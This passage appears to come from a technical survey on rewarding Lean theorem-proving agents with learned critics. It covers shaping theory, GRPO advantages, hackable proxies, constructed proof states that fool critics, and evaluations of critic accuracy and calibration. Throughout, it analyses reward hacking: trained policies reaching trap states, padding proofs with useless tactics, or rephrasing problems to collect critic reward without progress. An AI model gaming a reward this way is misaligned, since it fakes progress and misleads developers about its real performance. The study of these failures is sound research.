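*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents, considers a harder case, in which the potential function Φ scores the policy's own predictions. The leftover term −Φ(s_0) then depends on the policy, so a policy could raise its return by changing the scores instead of proving more theorems. The same concern applies to a prover that uses one network for both tactics and scores, since updating the tactics can also shift the scores.

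The potential also has to be the same function for every attempt. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* rewards individual tactics according to Lean's error messages, and shows that the rewards along any single attempt can be rewritten as differences in a potential. But any list of rewards can be rewritten this way, by setting the potential to zero at the end and working backwards.

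Under the paper's main settings, a failed attempt with four valid tactics and one error receives −0.05 four times and −0.1 once, so the opening state needs a potential of 0.3. A successful five-tactic proof receives 1 per tactic, so the same state needs a potential of −5. That potential should be constant, but it accounts for the entire difference in total reward between the two attempts. The paper therefore claims no guarantee that its rewards preserve the best policy, and offers the potential only as a way to understand them.

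### Baseline, bootstrap or added reward

Correct shaping turns out to be closely related to using the critic as a baseline. Start the telescoping sum at step t instead of at the beginning. With a final potential of zero, the shaped return from there is

G_t − Φ(s_t).

With full returns, potential-based shaping subtracts the critic's score for the current state from the return, just as a policy-gradient algorithm does when it uses that score as a baseline. Shaping is therefore as safe as a baseline, but it also adds no preference for states the critic scores highly.

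The critic's errors matter more in algorithms that bootstrap, the usual name for replacing later rewards with the critic's score of a later state. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's score. A widely used method, generalised advantage estimation, blends these errors over the rest of the attempt:

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}.

With λ = 1, the scores telescope and A_t is the full return minus the baseline. With λ = 0, the next state is the only later state that affects A_t.

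In the `exfalso` example, λ = 0 gives the tactic an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, against 0.1 for induction. With γ = 1 and a larger λ, the advantage also includes the loss of 0.8 when the attempt fails, multiplied by λ once for each tactic after `exfalso`. If λ is 0.95 and the next tactic ends the attempt, the advantage of `exfalso` is 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26. If the attempt instead fails on the tenth tactic after `exfalso`, and every state until then scores 0.8, the advantage is about +0.02. A bad tactic can thus get a slightly positive advantage when a long attempt makes no progress, even with λ close to 1.

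The table compares the signals that `exfalso` receives when the attempt fails, with a discount of 1.

| Use of the critic | Signal for `exfalso` | Can its errors bias learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with full returns | −0.3 | No, they only add noise |
| One-step bootstrap | 0.5 | Yes, while the errors last |
| Rise in score as reward, final potential zero | −0.3 | No, with full returns |
| Rise in score as reward, end score kept | 0.5 | Yes, even at the optimum |
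| Raw score as reward | 0.8 for each state that scores 0.8 | Yes, even at the optimum |

Bootstrapping errors may correct themselves if the critic keeps learning from the prover's attempts, because repeated failures to prove `False` should lower the critic's score for that goal and remove the bias. A frozen critic used as a reward can't correct its errors this way.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

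Another family of algorithms does without a learned baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes several attempts at each theorem and compares their total rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four attempts start at a critic score of 0.3 and all time out, three at 0.4 and one in the trap at 0.9. If the end scores are kept, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The advantages are then −0.58 for each of the first three attempts and +1.73 for the one in the trap. Multiplying the shaping reward by 0.01 to limit its influence would not change these advantages, because it would also divide the standard deviation by 100.

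A proof in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* implies that the shaping reward can be a tiny share of the return and still decide what the policy learns. The proof covers groups in which every attempt fails and shaping accounts for most of the differences in reward. In such groups, the shaping reward stops mattering only if all the attempts end with nearly the same score.

If one of the three honest attempts in the group finds a proof and the weight is 0.01, the trap's advantage drops to −0.57, almost as low as the −0.58 of the honest failures. But a policy that proves a theorem 1% of the time will find no proof in about 96% of its groups of four attempts.

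Setting the final potentials to zero keeps the trap from earning the highest reward, but all four failed attempts then receive −0.3, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a discount of 1, the final score is the only part of the shaping total that can rank failed attempts, and the theorem requires the developer to remove it. A developer who gives GRPO only each attempt's total therefore can't have both the theorem's guarantee and a useful signal from failed attempts.

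Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would make a small weight matter again. But Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up convergence because it adapts the size of each update to the problem. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable, so the choice may matter less for large models.

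### Before training reaches the optimum

The theorem compares policies by their true average returns, which a learner can only estimate. Training also stops when the compute runs out, often long before the policy is optimal. A wrong critic can therefore do lasting harm even if the shaping formula is correct.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. It shows that a learner with shaping from a fixed potential Φ makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose estimates start at Q(s, a) = Φ(s). When the critic's scores are used as the potential, they therefore act as initial estimates that the learner corrects with experience.

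At `False`, every tactic would start with an estimate of 0.8. If each failed tactic ends the attempt and moves its estimate a tenth of the way to zero, a tactic's estimate falls below 0.4, the score of the state after induction, on its seventh failure. But the learner values a state by its most promising tactic, so with ten tactics available, it needs about 70 failures before `False` looks worse than induction. A real prover can write far more than ten tactics and meets new states in almost every theorem. Its neural network can carry both corrections and mistakes from one state to similar ones.

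Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence doesn't hold when the critic changes, because initial value estimates can't reflect later scores. For a single learner, this affects which states it explores but not which policy is best.

### When a higher score can mean fewer proofs

Developers who reward something other than the outcome use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, and as unhackable otherwise.

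In the trap example, the honest policy succeeds 20% of the time and the trap policy never succeeds. If the critic's final scores are kept as potentials, the trap policy still gets the higher shaped return, 0.60 compared with 0.42. If the final potentials are set to zero, the shaped return ranks all policies exactly as the outcome reward does, so it is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies under consideration include all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

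Part of the argument compares a policy with random mixtures of the best and worst policies. Suppose the critic and the outcome reward agree on which policies those are. Before each attempt, the prover could pick the best policy with a fixed probability, or otherwise the worst, and follow it for the whole attempt. Now suppose a third policy has the same success rate as a mixture that picks the best policy 10% of the time, but the same critic score as one that picks it 60% of the time. A mixture that picks it 35% of the time would prove more theorems than the third policy but receive a lower critic score, so the critic's score is a hackable proxy. To avoid this, the two percentages would have to match for every policy, and then the two rewards would rank all policies identically.

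Provers don't normally toss such coins, but Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose actions based only on the current state. The result also holds among policies with close to the highest proxy return, so a developer can't avoid it by excluding policies with low proxy returns.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. However, a critic trained on proof data may not be such a proxy.

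This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either of them. A proxy can also fail the standard by giving a low score to a policy that proves many theorems, though a prover rewarded by the critic is unlikely to find that policy. Almost every learned critic is therefore hackable when its raw score is the reward, but we can infer little from this alone about how often provers will exploit it.

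*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the more practical requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy, such as the prover before reinforcement learning. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

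By this measure, a few harmless disagreements don't matter, but a rare state that the critic scores too highly still does. If the base prover reaches that state once in 10,000 attempts, the critic's error there hardly affects the correlation. But a policy trained to maximise the score could go there every time and prove less than it did before training.

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, derive a positive result for a prover that always picks the tactic with the highest estimated chance of success. If those estimates are never off by more than ε, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most

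2 × (average number of steps) × ε,

where the average includes failed attempts. With ten steps and errors of at most 0.01, the loss is at most 20 percentage points.

The estimates must be this accurate throughout the region the prover visits, and that region must include a best tactic for each state. Sonoda and colleagues warn that the bound no longer applies if a new prover leaves the region. Their result concerns choosing tactics with a critic, but the warning applies at least as much to training with one, because each update changes which states the prover visits.

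### Whose progress the critic measures

A state's chance of success depends on who continues from it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied this in natural-language mathematics. They measure the progress of a step by its advantage under a second policy, μ, which takes over the unfinished solution:

A^μ(s, a) = (μ's chance of success after step a) − (μ's chance before it).

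The training update then weights each step by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the chance that the policy in training, π, succeeds after the step, and α sets the size of the bonus.

If μ is the same policy as π, the bonus makes the update larger without changing its direction. This is because Q^π and A^π differ only by π's chance of success before the step, which doesn't depend on the step chosen and cancels on average. A critic that perfectly predicted the current prover's chances would therefore improve on the outcome reward alone here only by reducing noise.

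A very strong second policy doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost any proof state. For example, a prover that can use `omega` can already prove `0 + n = n`, so the induction step counts as no progress. A very weak policy also shows no progress, because it fails from every state.

Setlur and colleagues suggest defining μ as several tries by the current policy, with μ succeeding if any try works. If a step raises the chance that a single try succeeds from 5% to 10%, it raises the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds from about 19% to 34%, so the step stands out more. With 100 tries, the chance rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%.

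In theory, μ helps most if it distinguishes between the steps π might take and doesn't disagree too strongly with π about which are better. μ can even be weaker than π. A toy task illustrated this by having a policy produce a hidden sequence of symbols. A well-chosen μ made training ten times as sample-efficient as the outcome reward alone, while a μ that was too weak or too strong gave little benefit. The task used exact values for μ's progress, so it doesn't test what happens when a critic overrates a state.

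Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding μ's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. With a strong μ, the trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. Rephrasing leaves a strong μ's chance of success high, so the policies could collect reward without making progress.

Rewarding the change avoids that failure but doesn't restore the shaping theorem's guarantee. A tactic leads to one state, so A^μ is a difference in potential. Summed to the end of the attempt, these differences would equal the outcome minus a constant, but Setlur and colleagues' update credits each step only with its immediate change. A^μ can therefore influence what π learns, even when it is a poor measure of progress for π. A tactic that prepares a goal for `omega` is progress for a prover that uses `omega`, but may be a dead end for one that never does.

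Critics in formal proving also measure progress for a particular prover. Li and colleagues' critic, for example, estimates how likely a policy is to succeed when it uses search. If a developer used it to reward a prover that writes one tactic after another without searching, the prover could earn reward for reaching states that only a search is likely to finish.

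## Proof states that look easier than they are

A critic that reads proof states as text may learn that few or short goals usually mean the proof is nearly done. That is probably often true, but a legal tactic can also make a state look nearly done while moving it further from a proof or making a proof impossible. The Lean examples below are constructed, so they show which mistakes a critic could make, not how often trained critics make them.

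### One tactic from provable to unprovable

This goal is true, because n = 2 works:

```
⊢ ∃ n : Nat, n ≠ 0 ∧ n * n = 2 * n
```

The tactic `refine ⟨0, ?_⟩` proposes 0 as the value of n and leaves

```
⊢ 0 ≠ 0 ∧ 0 * 0 = 2 * 0
```

Removing the quantifier is progress only if the proposed number is right. Proposing 0 shortens the goal and satisfies the equation, but the goal can't be proved because it also requires `0 ≠ 0`, which is false. Proposing 2 leaves `2 ≠ 0 ∧ 2 * 2 = 2 * 2`, which has the same number of characters, and Lean can prove it by calculation.

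A competent critic would probably give `0 ≠ 0` a low score, but larger numbers make a false goal harder to detect. Suppose the goal is to find an n above 40 for which n² + n + 41 is prime. Choosing 42 leads to `Nat.Prime 1847`, which is true, while choosing 41 leads to `Nat.Prime 1763`, which is false because 1763 is 41 × 43. The two goals have the same form, so a critic can't use their form to distinguish them.

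Choosing the wrong side of a disjunction, the unsafe step described earlier, can be just as hard to detect. From `n + 1 = 0 ∨ 0 < n + 1`, the tactic `left` leaves the false goal `n + 1 = 0`, and `right` leaves the true goal `0 < n + 1`. Both goals are nine characters long, and the false one looks easy because provers often close short equations in a single step.

With `exfalso`, only the hypotheses decide whether a proof exists. Suppose the goal is `n ≠ 0`. It follows from `h : n < 0`, which no natural number satisfies, and also from `h : 0 < n`. After `exfalso`, the two states are

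```
n : Nat, h : n < 0 ⊢ False
n : Nat, h : 0 < n ⊢ False
```

The top state is provable and the bottom one is not, though they contain the same symbols. Some early provers could not have distinguished them. *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (2019) describes a system whose input features ignored the order of a function's arguments, so f(a, b) and f(b, a) had the same features. But A = B and B = A needed different inferences, so the developers added argument order to the features.

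Deleting a hypothesis also shortens the state. In

```
a b : Nat, h : a ≤ b ⊢ a ≤ b + 1
```

the goal follows from `h`. Lean nonetheless accepts `clear h`, because the goal doesn't mention `h` by name. What remains is `a ≤ b + 1` for arbitrary a and b, which fails for a = 2 and b = 0. Clearing is useful when a hypothesis is irrelevant, so a critic can't simply treat it as a mistake.

A tactic can also weaken a hypothesis without deleting it. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tactic that turns x > 1 into x > 0. If the goal is x · x > x, the original hypothesis is enough to prove it, but the new one is not, because x = 1 satisfies the new hypothesis and makes the goal false. The tactic changes neither the length of the text nor the number of goals.

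A policy can learn some of these traps more easily than others. Proposing 0 can earn a reward only on existential statements, and `left` only on disjunctions. But `exfalso` works on almost any goal, and most sizeable states have a hypothesis to clear. If a critic rewarded short states, the policy could learn to use `exfalso` or `clear` on all kinds of goals.

### Closing a goal without getting closer

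Consider a proof that needs two inequalities joined together:

```
a b c : Nat, hab : a ≤ b, hbc : b ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c
```

The tactic `apply Nat.le_trans` uses transitivity, which needs a number in the middle. Lean writes the undecided number as `?m` and leaves the goals `a ≤ ?m` and `?m ≤ c`. It also lists a third goal for the number itself, as Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, note in a similar example. Whatever closes `a ≤ ?m` also fixes the value of `?m`:

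| Tactic for `a ≤ ?m` | Value of `?m` | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `exact hab` | b | `b ≤ c`, which is the hypothesis `hbc` |
| `exact Nat.le_refl a` | a | `a ≤ c`, the original goal |
| `exact Nat.le_add_right a 1` | a + 1 | `a + 1 ≤ c`, which is false when a, b and c are equal |

All three tactics succeed and cut the number of goals from three to one. If failed proof attempts received the goal-counting bonus described earlier, each tactic would get 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. But one tactic leaves the proof a step from completion, one returns it to an earlier point, and one makes it impossible to finish.

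The circular version needs only the fact that a ≤ a, so the policy could repeat it until the attempt ends. A filter for repeated states should catch it if the filter ignores case labels, the names Lean displays above goals to show where they came from. The repeated goal usually has a label that the original lacked, so a filter that compares raw text would treat it as new.

Induction, by contrast, makes the state look worse. In the notation used here, the state `n : Nat ⊢ 0 + n = n` has 19 characters. Induction turns it into two goals with 56 characters in total. Splitting into cases also gives two goals, but with only 40 characters in total because there is no induction hypothesis. Applying `exfalso` leaves one goal with 15 characters. A critic that relied on length would therefore rank `exfalso` first and induction last.

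Long proof states could also mislead a critic. Kripner and colleagues observe that proof states in languages like Lean tend to grow as a search goes on. A critic trained on them might learn that long states come late in a proof, and then overrate a state that is long only because the prover has added useless hypotheses.

### What the number of goals measures

The number of goals displayed depends partly on how Lean presents them. The conjunction `p ∧ q` is one goal, and the tactic `constructor` splits it into two, `p` and `q`, without changing how much is left to prove. A prover that splits early will seem to have more work left than one that waits.

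Lean also lets the user focus on one goal by starting a line with a dot. The other goals are hidden until that one is proved. If two goals are open and a critic reads the state inside the focused block, the goal count falls from two to one before the prover has proved anything.

Undecided values such as `?m` inflate the number of open goals. Applying transitivity can turn one inequality into three goals, two of them inequalities and the third requiring only a number for `?m`. A single tactic can then prove one of the inequalities and fix the value of `?m`, which closes two goals at once.

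The length of a goal is not a reliable measure of its difficulty, because definitions can shorten the goal. Mathlib has a definition called `FermatLastTheorem`, so Fermat's Last Theorem can appear as a one-word goal.

A critic that scores each goal separately does not receive the number of goals as input, but the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Kripner and colleagues built their tool to split states into separate goals, and they argue that simpler states make the critic's task easier.

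### Pairs of states that would test a critic

Early critics used an explicit list of features. The one in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) learned from features extracted from the open goals, the active path and the partial proof as a whole. Critics built on language models take text as input, so a developer can't look up which features they use, but can change one feature at a time and see whether the score changes.

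Two kinds of pairs are useful. States that look different but need essentially the same proof should get similar scores, and states that look alike should get very different scores if only one is provable. In the last row of the table, the hypotheses on a, b and c are those from the transitivity example.

| Feature | Scores should be close | Provable state, then unprovable state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | `⊢ n ≤ n ∧ 0 ≤ n`, and the same conjunction split into two goals | `⊢ 0 < n + 1`, then `⊢ n + 1 = 0` |
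| Text length | `n : Nat ⊢ n ≤ n`, and `n j k : Nat, h : j = k ⊢ n ≤ n` | `h : x > 1 ⊢ x * x > x`, then `h : x > 0 ⊢ x * x > x` |
| Case labels | `⊢ n ≤ n` with and without the label `case right` | `case left ⊢ 2 ≠ 0`, then `case left ⊢ 0 ≠ 0` |
| Familiar closing patterns | `⊢ 0 < n + 1`, and `⊢ n + 1 > 0` | `h : n < 0 ⊢ False`, then `h : 0 < n ⊢ False` |
| Tactic history | `⊢ a ≤ c` at the start, and again after the circular use of transitivity | `⊢ b ≤ c`, then `⊢ a + 1 ≤ c`, both reached by `apply` and `exact` |

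The tests of tactic history matter only for critics that see earlier tactics as well as the current state. Renaming variables and reordering hypotheses would give more pairs of states whose scores should match. The name `ih` is worth testing separately, because a critic could learn to score a state higher when a hypothesis has that name, regardless of what the hypothesis states.

Some of these features do carry information. *MPS-Prover* (Liang, Song et al., 2025) uses two of them as hand-written search rules, one picking the state with the shortest text and the other picking the state with the fewest occurrences of the word "case". A critic can reasonably give these features some weight. The paired tests would show whether it lets them outweigh the mathematics.

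Different scores for equivalent states may be accurate if the critic predicts the chance that a particular prover will finish, and that prover does better with one wording than another. To check this, the developer would have to run the prover many times from both states and compare its success rates with the scores. The unprovable states do not need this test, because the right score is zero for every prover, and a program that tries small numbers would find most of the counterexamples above.

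### Provers on reworded problems

No published study appears to have tested a proof-state critic by renaming variables, reordering hypotheses or adding irrelevant ones. Several studies have tested provers on reworded problems and show the wording often affects the results.

Olejniczak and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests. They had the language model GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 rewrites of each of the 488 problems in miniF2F, and had it rename the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of the rewrites. They removed rewrites that made a problem trivial or needlessly complicated, and kept the rest only if Lean proofs showed they were equivalent to the original. This left 5,726 statements. They made 64 attempts at each statement with provers that write a proof directly and 32 with provers that reason at length first.

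With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 78.4% of the original validation problems, but only 71.1% when given a random rewrite of each. On the test problems, its success rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. Developers use validation problems to choose between models, and Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger validation drop to the influence of the problems' wording on that choice.

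The provers that reason first lost less. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B fell from 68.8% to 65.2% on the validation problems with one attempt each, and from 83.2% to 82.2% with 32 attempts each. The effects on some individual problems were much larger than these averages. In some cases a prover failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite.

These were whole-proof provers, so the results may not carry over to the step-by-step provers that critics usually work with. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that a step-by-step prover without search has some built-in consistency, because it sees only the current state and so treats it the same way however it was reached. A critic that reads only the state would likewise not be misled by tactic history, but a renamed variable could still mislead either model because it changes the text of the state.

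In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested InternLM2.5-StepProver, the step-by-step prover for which Wu and colleagues trained their pairwise critic. Experts reformulated 30 problems so that they looked substantially different but needed the same reasoning. InternLM2.5-StepProver solved three problems only in their original form and two only in the new form, a difference too small to mean anything. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six only in the original form and none only in the new form. Some changes went beyond wording. One replaced an explicit formula for a triangle's points with "the smallest convex set" containing its corners, which may well need an extra lemma in Lean.

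The largest drops come from problems that are related but not equivalent. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes two variants of each of 75 elementary inequalities. One variant states the inequality for two separate sets of variables and multiplies or adds the results. The other substitutes an expression such as a square for each variable. With 3,200 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover solved 80% of the originals that rely on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but 44% of the doubled versions and 64% of the substituted ones. Part of this drop is expected because a doubled problem needs more steps. But performance stayed poor even when the prompt included a formal proof of the original.

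Names alone seem to matter less for stronger models. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) scrambled the names of definitions, axioms and theorems in 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from scratch. Li used six levels of scrambling, from none to complete, and ran each model five times on every problem at each level. Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2. With only 68 problems, the study could have missed a small drop in those three. All five models took longer when the names were scrambled.

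Developers can train for consistency directly. In *EvolProver*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrote training problems with seven rules that preserve their meaning, including one that reorders hypotheses. Their prover solved 53.9% of one benchmark, compared with 44.7% for a version trained on the original data. They also added problems from other fields and of varied difficulty, so the rewrites account for only part of that gain. Such rewriting could also produce training data for a critic, since equivalent states could share a label.

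That would be right for a critic that estimates whether a goal is provable, but not necessarily for one that estimates a particular prover's chances of proving it. In *ProofCompass* (2025), a prover needed 12 attempts on average to solve one number theory problem when the guiding lemmas came from its own earlier attempts, and 17.25 when a general language model wrote equivalent lemmas in a different style. The comparison rests on four runs, but if the difference is real, an accurate critic of that prover should score the familiar wording higher. A prover rewarded by such a critic could then earn reward by rewriting goals in its preferred style, which might help it finish the proof or might only use up steps.

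The nearest published test of a critic-like model concerns a different task. In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to predict whether a known statement would be useful for proving a conjecture. A model trained with the original variable names overfitted to them and did badly when the names were permuted. Their own design represents each formula as a graph in which every variable has the same label, so renaming variables can't change its prediction. The graph still records which quantifier binds each variable, and a further version also records the order of arguments, so it can distinguish n < 0 from 0 < n.

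## Accuracy tests on held-out proof states

Developers usually check a critic on held-out proof states, which come from theorems not in its training data. They compare the critic's prediction for each state with a known answer, such as the number of steps left in a finished proof.

In *GamePad*, Huang, Dhariwal and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind on the Coq proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups. They took 83,478 proof states from 1,602 lemmas and trained models to predict whether the end of the proof was close (up to about five steps away), far (about 20 or more) or in between. Always guessing the most common answer was right 53.7% of the time. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as goal size and the number of hypotheses, reached 57.4%, and the best neural network reached 68.4%. The network had therefore learned to use information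 beyond those features, though it may still have relied on other superficial cues.

Huang and colleagues put all the states of each lemma in either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring states in a proof often look alike and have similar step counts, so a critic trained on one could predict the other's count without estimating its difficulty.

### Exact step counts in Lean

George and colleagues also split their data by theorem. They tested their step-counting critic, which learns only from successful proofs, on 8,820 held-out states, first giving it the proof state alone and then adding the tactics used so far. Accuracy here is the share of states for which the critic predicted the exact number of remaining steps. The mean error is the average gap, in steps, between the predicted and correct numbers.

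| Proof length | States | Accuracy, state only | Accuracy, with history | Mean error, state only | Mean error, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,820 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 1,170 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 567 | 49.2% | 69.8% | 6.95 | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 563 | 61.8% | 75.4% | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| 21 or more | 3,700 | 61.1% | 78.2% | 8.45 | 5.05 |
| All | 8,820 | 62.5% | 75.8% | 5.08 | 3.15 |

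The mean error is 3.15 steps, but three quarters of the predictions are exactly right. The other 24.2% account for all of the error, so they are off by an average of 3.15/0.242, or about 13 steps. Without the history, wrong predictions are off by an average of 13.5 steps. The history therefore makes wrong predictions less common but hardly reduces the size of their errors. When George and colleagues built the critic on a different language model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, accuracy rose to 79.4% and the mean error fell to 2.95 steps, but the average error among wrong predictions grew to about 14 steps.

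For a prover rewarded by the critic, the direction of a miss matters as well as its size. Predicting too many steps underrates a state, while predicting too few overrates it. In proofs of up to five steps, the average miss with history is 5.2 steps. An underestimate that large would require predicting a negative number of steps, so at least some of these misses must be overestimates, which are harmless. In proofs of 21 steps or more, the average miss is 23 steps, so the critic could rate a state as almost finished when it is not. George and colleagues don't report the two directions separately.

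It is also odd that the critic does as well on the longest proofs as on the shortest. The exact number of steps depends on how a proof is written, so a critic that only judged the difficulty of the mathematics shouldn't be able to predict it correctly 78% of the time. The critic may do this well because some theorems in the test data have near-copies in the training data, which a split by theorem doesn't prevent.

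### What the tactic history adds

George and colleagues suggest that the proof history helps the critic infer where a proof is heading. If a proof has repeatedly taken logarithms, for example, the critic can recognise the strategy and estimate how much of it is left, much as a human reader would.

But the history also shows how many tactics the proof has used. If every proof in the training data had 20 steps, a critic could get a perfect score by subtracting the length of the history from 20, without reading the goal. Real proofs vary in length, so counting alone wouldn't work this well, but it could still help a critic that can guess the total length from the theorem or the style of the proof.

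The tactic history could improve accuracy by revealing either the proof's strategy or the current position in the proof, and the results fit both explanations. The history adds 8 percentage points of accuracy for the shortest proofs, 4 for proofs of 6 to 10 steps, 21 for those of 11 to 15, and 17 for the longest. Longer proofs have more history to reveal either one. George and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by replacing the tactics with a count of them, or by padding the history with tactics that do nothing.

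The difference would matter a lot if the critic's score became a reward. In the 20-step example, a prover could run 15 useless tactics and the critic could still predict that only five steps remained. Recognising the strategy is a better basis for a score, but a policy might still imitate the tactics that usually appear near the end of a proof. Every history in the test data leads to a finished proof, so the test can't show how the critic would respond to either behaviour.

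### Predicting whether a search will succeed

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the 244 test problems of miniF2F to test a success-predicting critic on failures too. The system first uses a general-purpose language model to generate five complete proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects all five, the system starts a search from the parts that Lean accepted.

The critic is the same language model with a different prompt. It reads the theorem, the rejected proofs and Lean's error messages, then estimates the probability that the search will succeed. Theorems rated below 0.1 get two rounds of search instead of ten. Acharya and colleagues tested the system with two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the main run with each model.

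| Critic's estimate | Solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved, GPT-6 Luna | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 | 48% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 | 81% |

The critic is good at identifying theorems that the search won't solve. The smaller budget could itself have caused the failures on low-rated theorems, but three other methods used their full budgets on the same theorems and none solved more than two of them with either model. Above 0.3, the estimate is almost no help in telling which theorems are easier. It is also too low between 0.1 and 0.3, where the search solved about half of the theorems. These groups are small, so a few different outcomes would change the percentages noticeably.

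With Claude Haiku 5.5, the critic called nine theorems false as stated, and with GPT-6 Luna it called 12 false. The system proved one of them, so that verdict was wrong. The other 20 verdicts may well be right, because miniF2F contains some false statements, but a failed search doesn't prove that a theorem is false.

Removing the critic made the search phase 41% more expensive with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 26% more expensive with GPT-6 Luna. The system also solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. Across three runs, the full system solved 212 to 214 theorems with Haiku and 202 to 204 with Luna, so the one extra theorem with Haiku is within the normal variation, but the total of 207 with Luna is slightly above it. The critic therefore saves a good deal of compute but may prevent a few proofs.

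These ratings are for whole theorems, the only inputs on which Acharya and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy. The critic also scores the partial proofs that the search reaches, which is closer to what a step reward does.

### Good rankings from bad probabilities

A critic is calibrated if the states it scores at 0.7 lead to success 70% of the time. Calibration matters more for a reward than for a search, which mostly depends on ranking the states correctly.

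A critic that always output the square root of the true chance of success would rank every state correctly. But if the reward were the rise in its score, a tactic that lifted the true chance from 1% to 4% and one that lifted it from 81% to 100% would both earn 0.1, even though the second adds more than six times as much to the chance of success.

No calibration study of this kind appears to exist for critics that score Lean proof states, but there are several for critics that score step-by-step solutions in ordinary language. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated each partial solution's chance of success by having a language model continue it many times, then compared these estimates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open critic of its size.

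The study's main measure groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. On MATH500, a set of competition problems similar to the critic's training data, the gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which of six models wrote the solutions. On the harder AIME problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Nearly all of the error came from overestimates, which made up 97% of the squared error for the model with the widest gap.

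Part of the problem is that the critic doesn't know who will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error as a sum of two parts. If policy π₁ produced the training labels and policy π₂ is now in use, then

score − π₂'s chance = (score − π₁'s chance) + (π₁'s chance − π₂'s chance).

Suppose the critic gives a state 0.8, and from that state π₁ would succeed 70% of the time and π₂ only 30%. The critic's total error for π₂ is 0.5, of which 0.1 is its error for π₁ and 0.4 comes from the change of policy. In experiments on problems that combine text and images, the critic's errors were centred near zero when the problems and the policy were both familiar. They were much larger on a type of geometry problem left out of training. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the critic overestimated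 its chances, especially on unfamiliar problems.

A held-out test with labels from π₁ measures only the first part. The second part will often be negative, because training usually makes a prover stronger, but it can be positive for some states. For example, if a proof needs a tactic that the policy has stopped using, an old label will make the state look too promising.

### States the tests leave out

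George and colleagues' test states come from the same kind of successful proofs as the training states, so none of them is unprovable. A critic could predict that every unprovable state is one step from completion and still score 75.8% on this test.

The test also contains none of the states that a policy would learn to reach once the critic's score became its reward. A good held-out score therefore holds only in the region the test covers. The guarantee for value-based provers that Sonoda and colleagues call a "trace-local diagnostic" has the same limitation, though it covers a wider region.

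Average error can understate this problem because a policy favors the states whose progress the critic overestimates most. If the critic predicts 20 too few remaining steps for 1% of states and is exact on the rest, its mean error is only 0.2 steps. But a prover that tries 32 tactics at each of ten steps generates 320 new states, and if the bad 1% are spread at random, it has a 96% chance of generating at least one of them.

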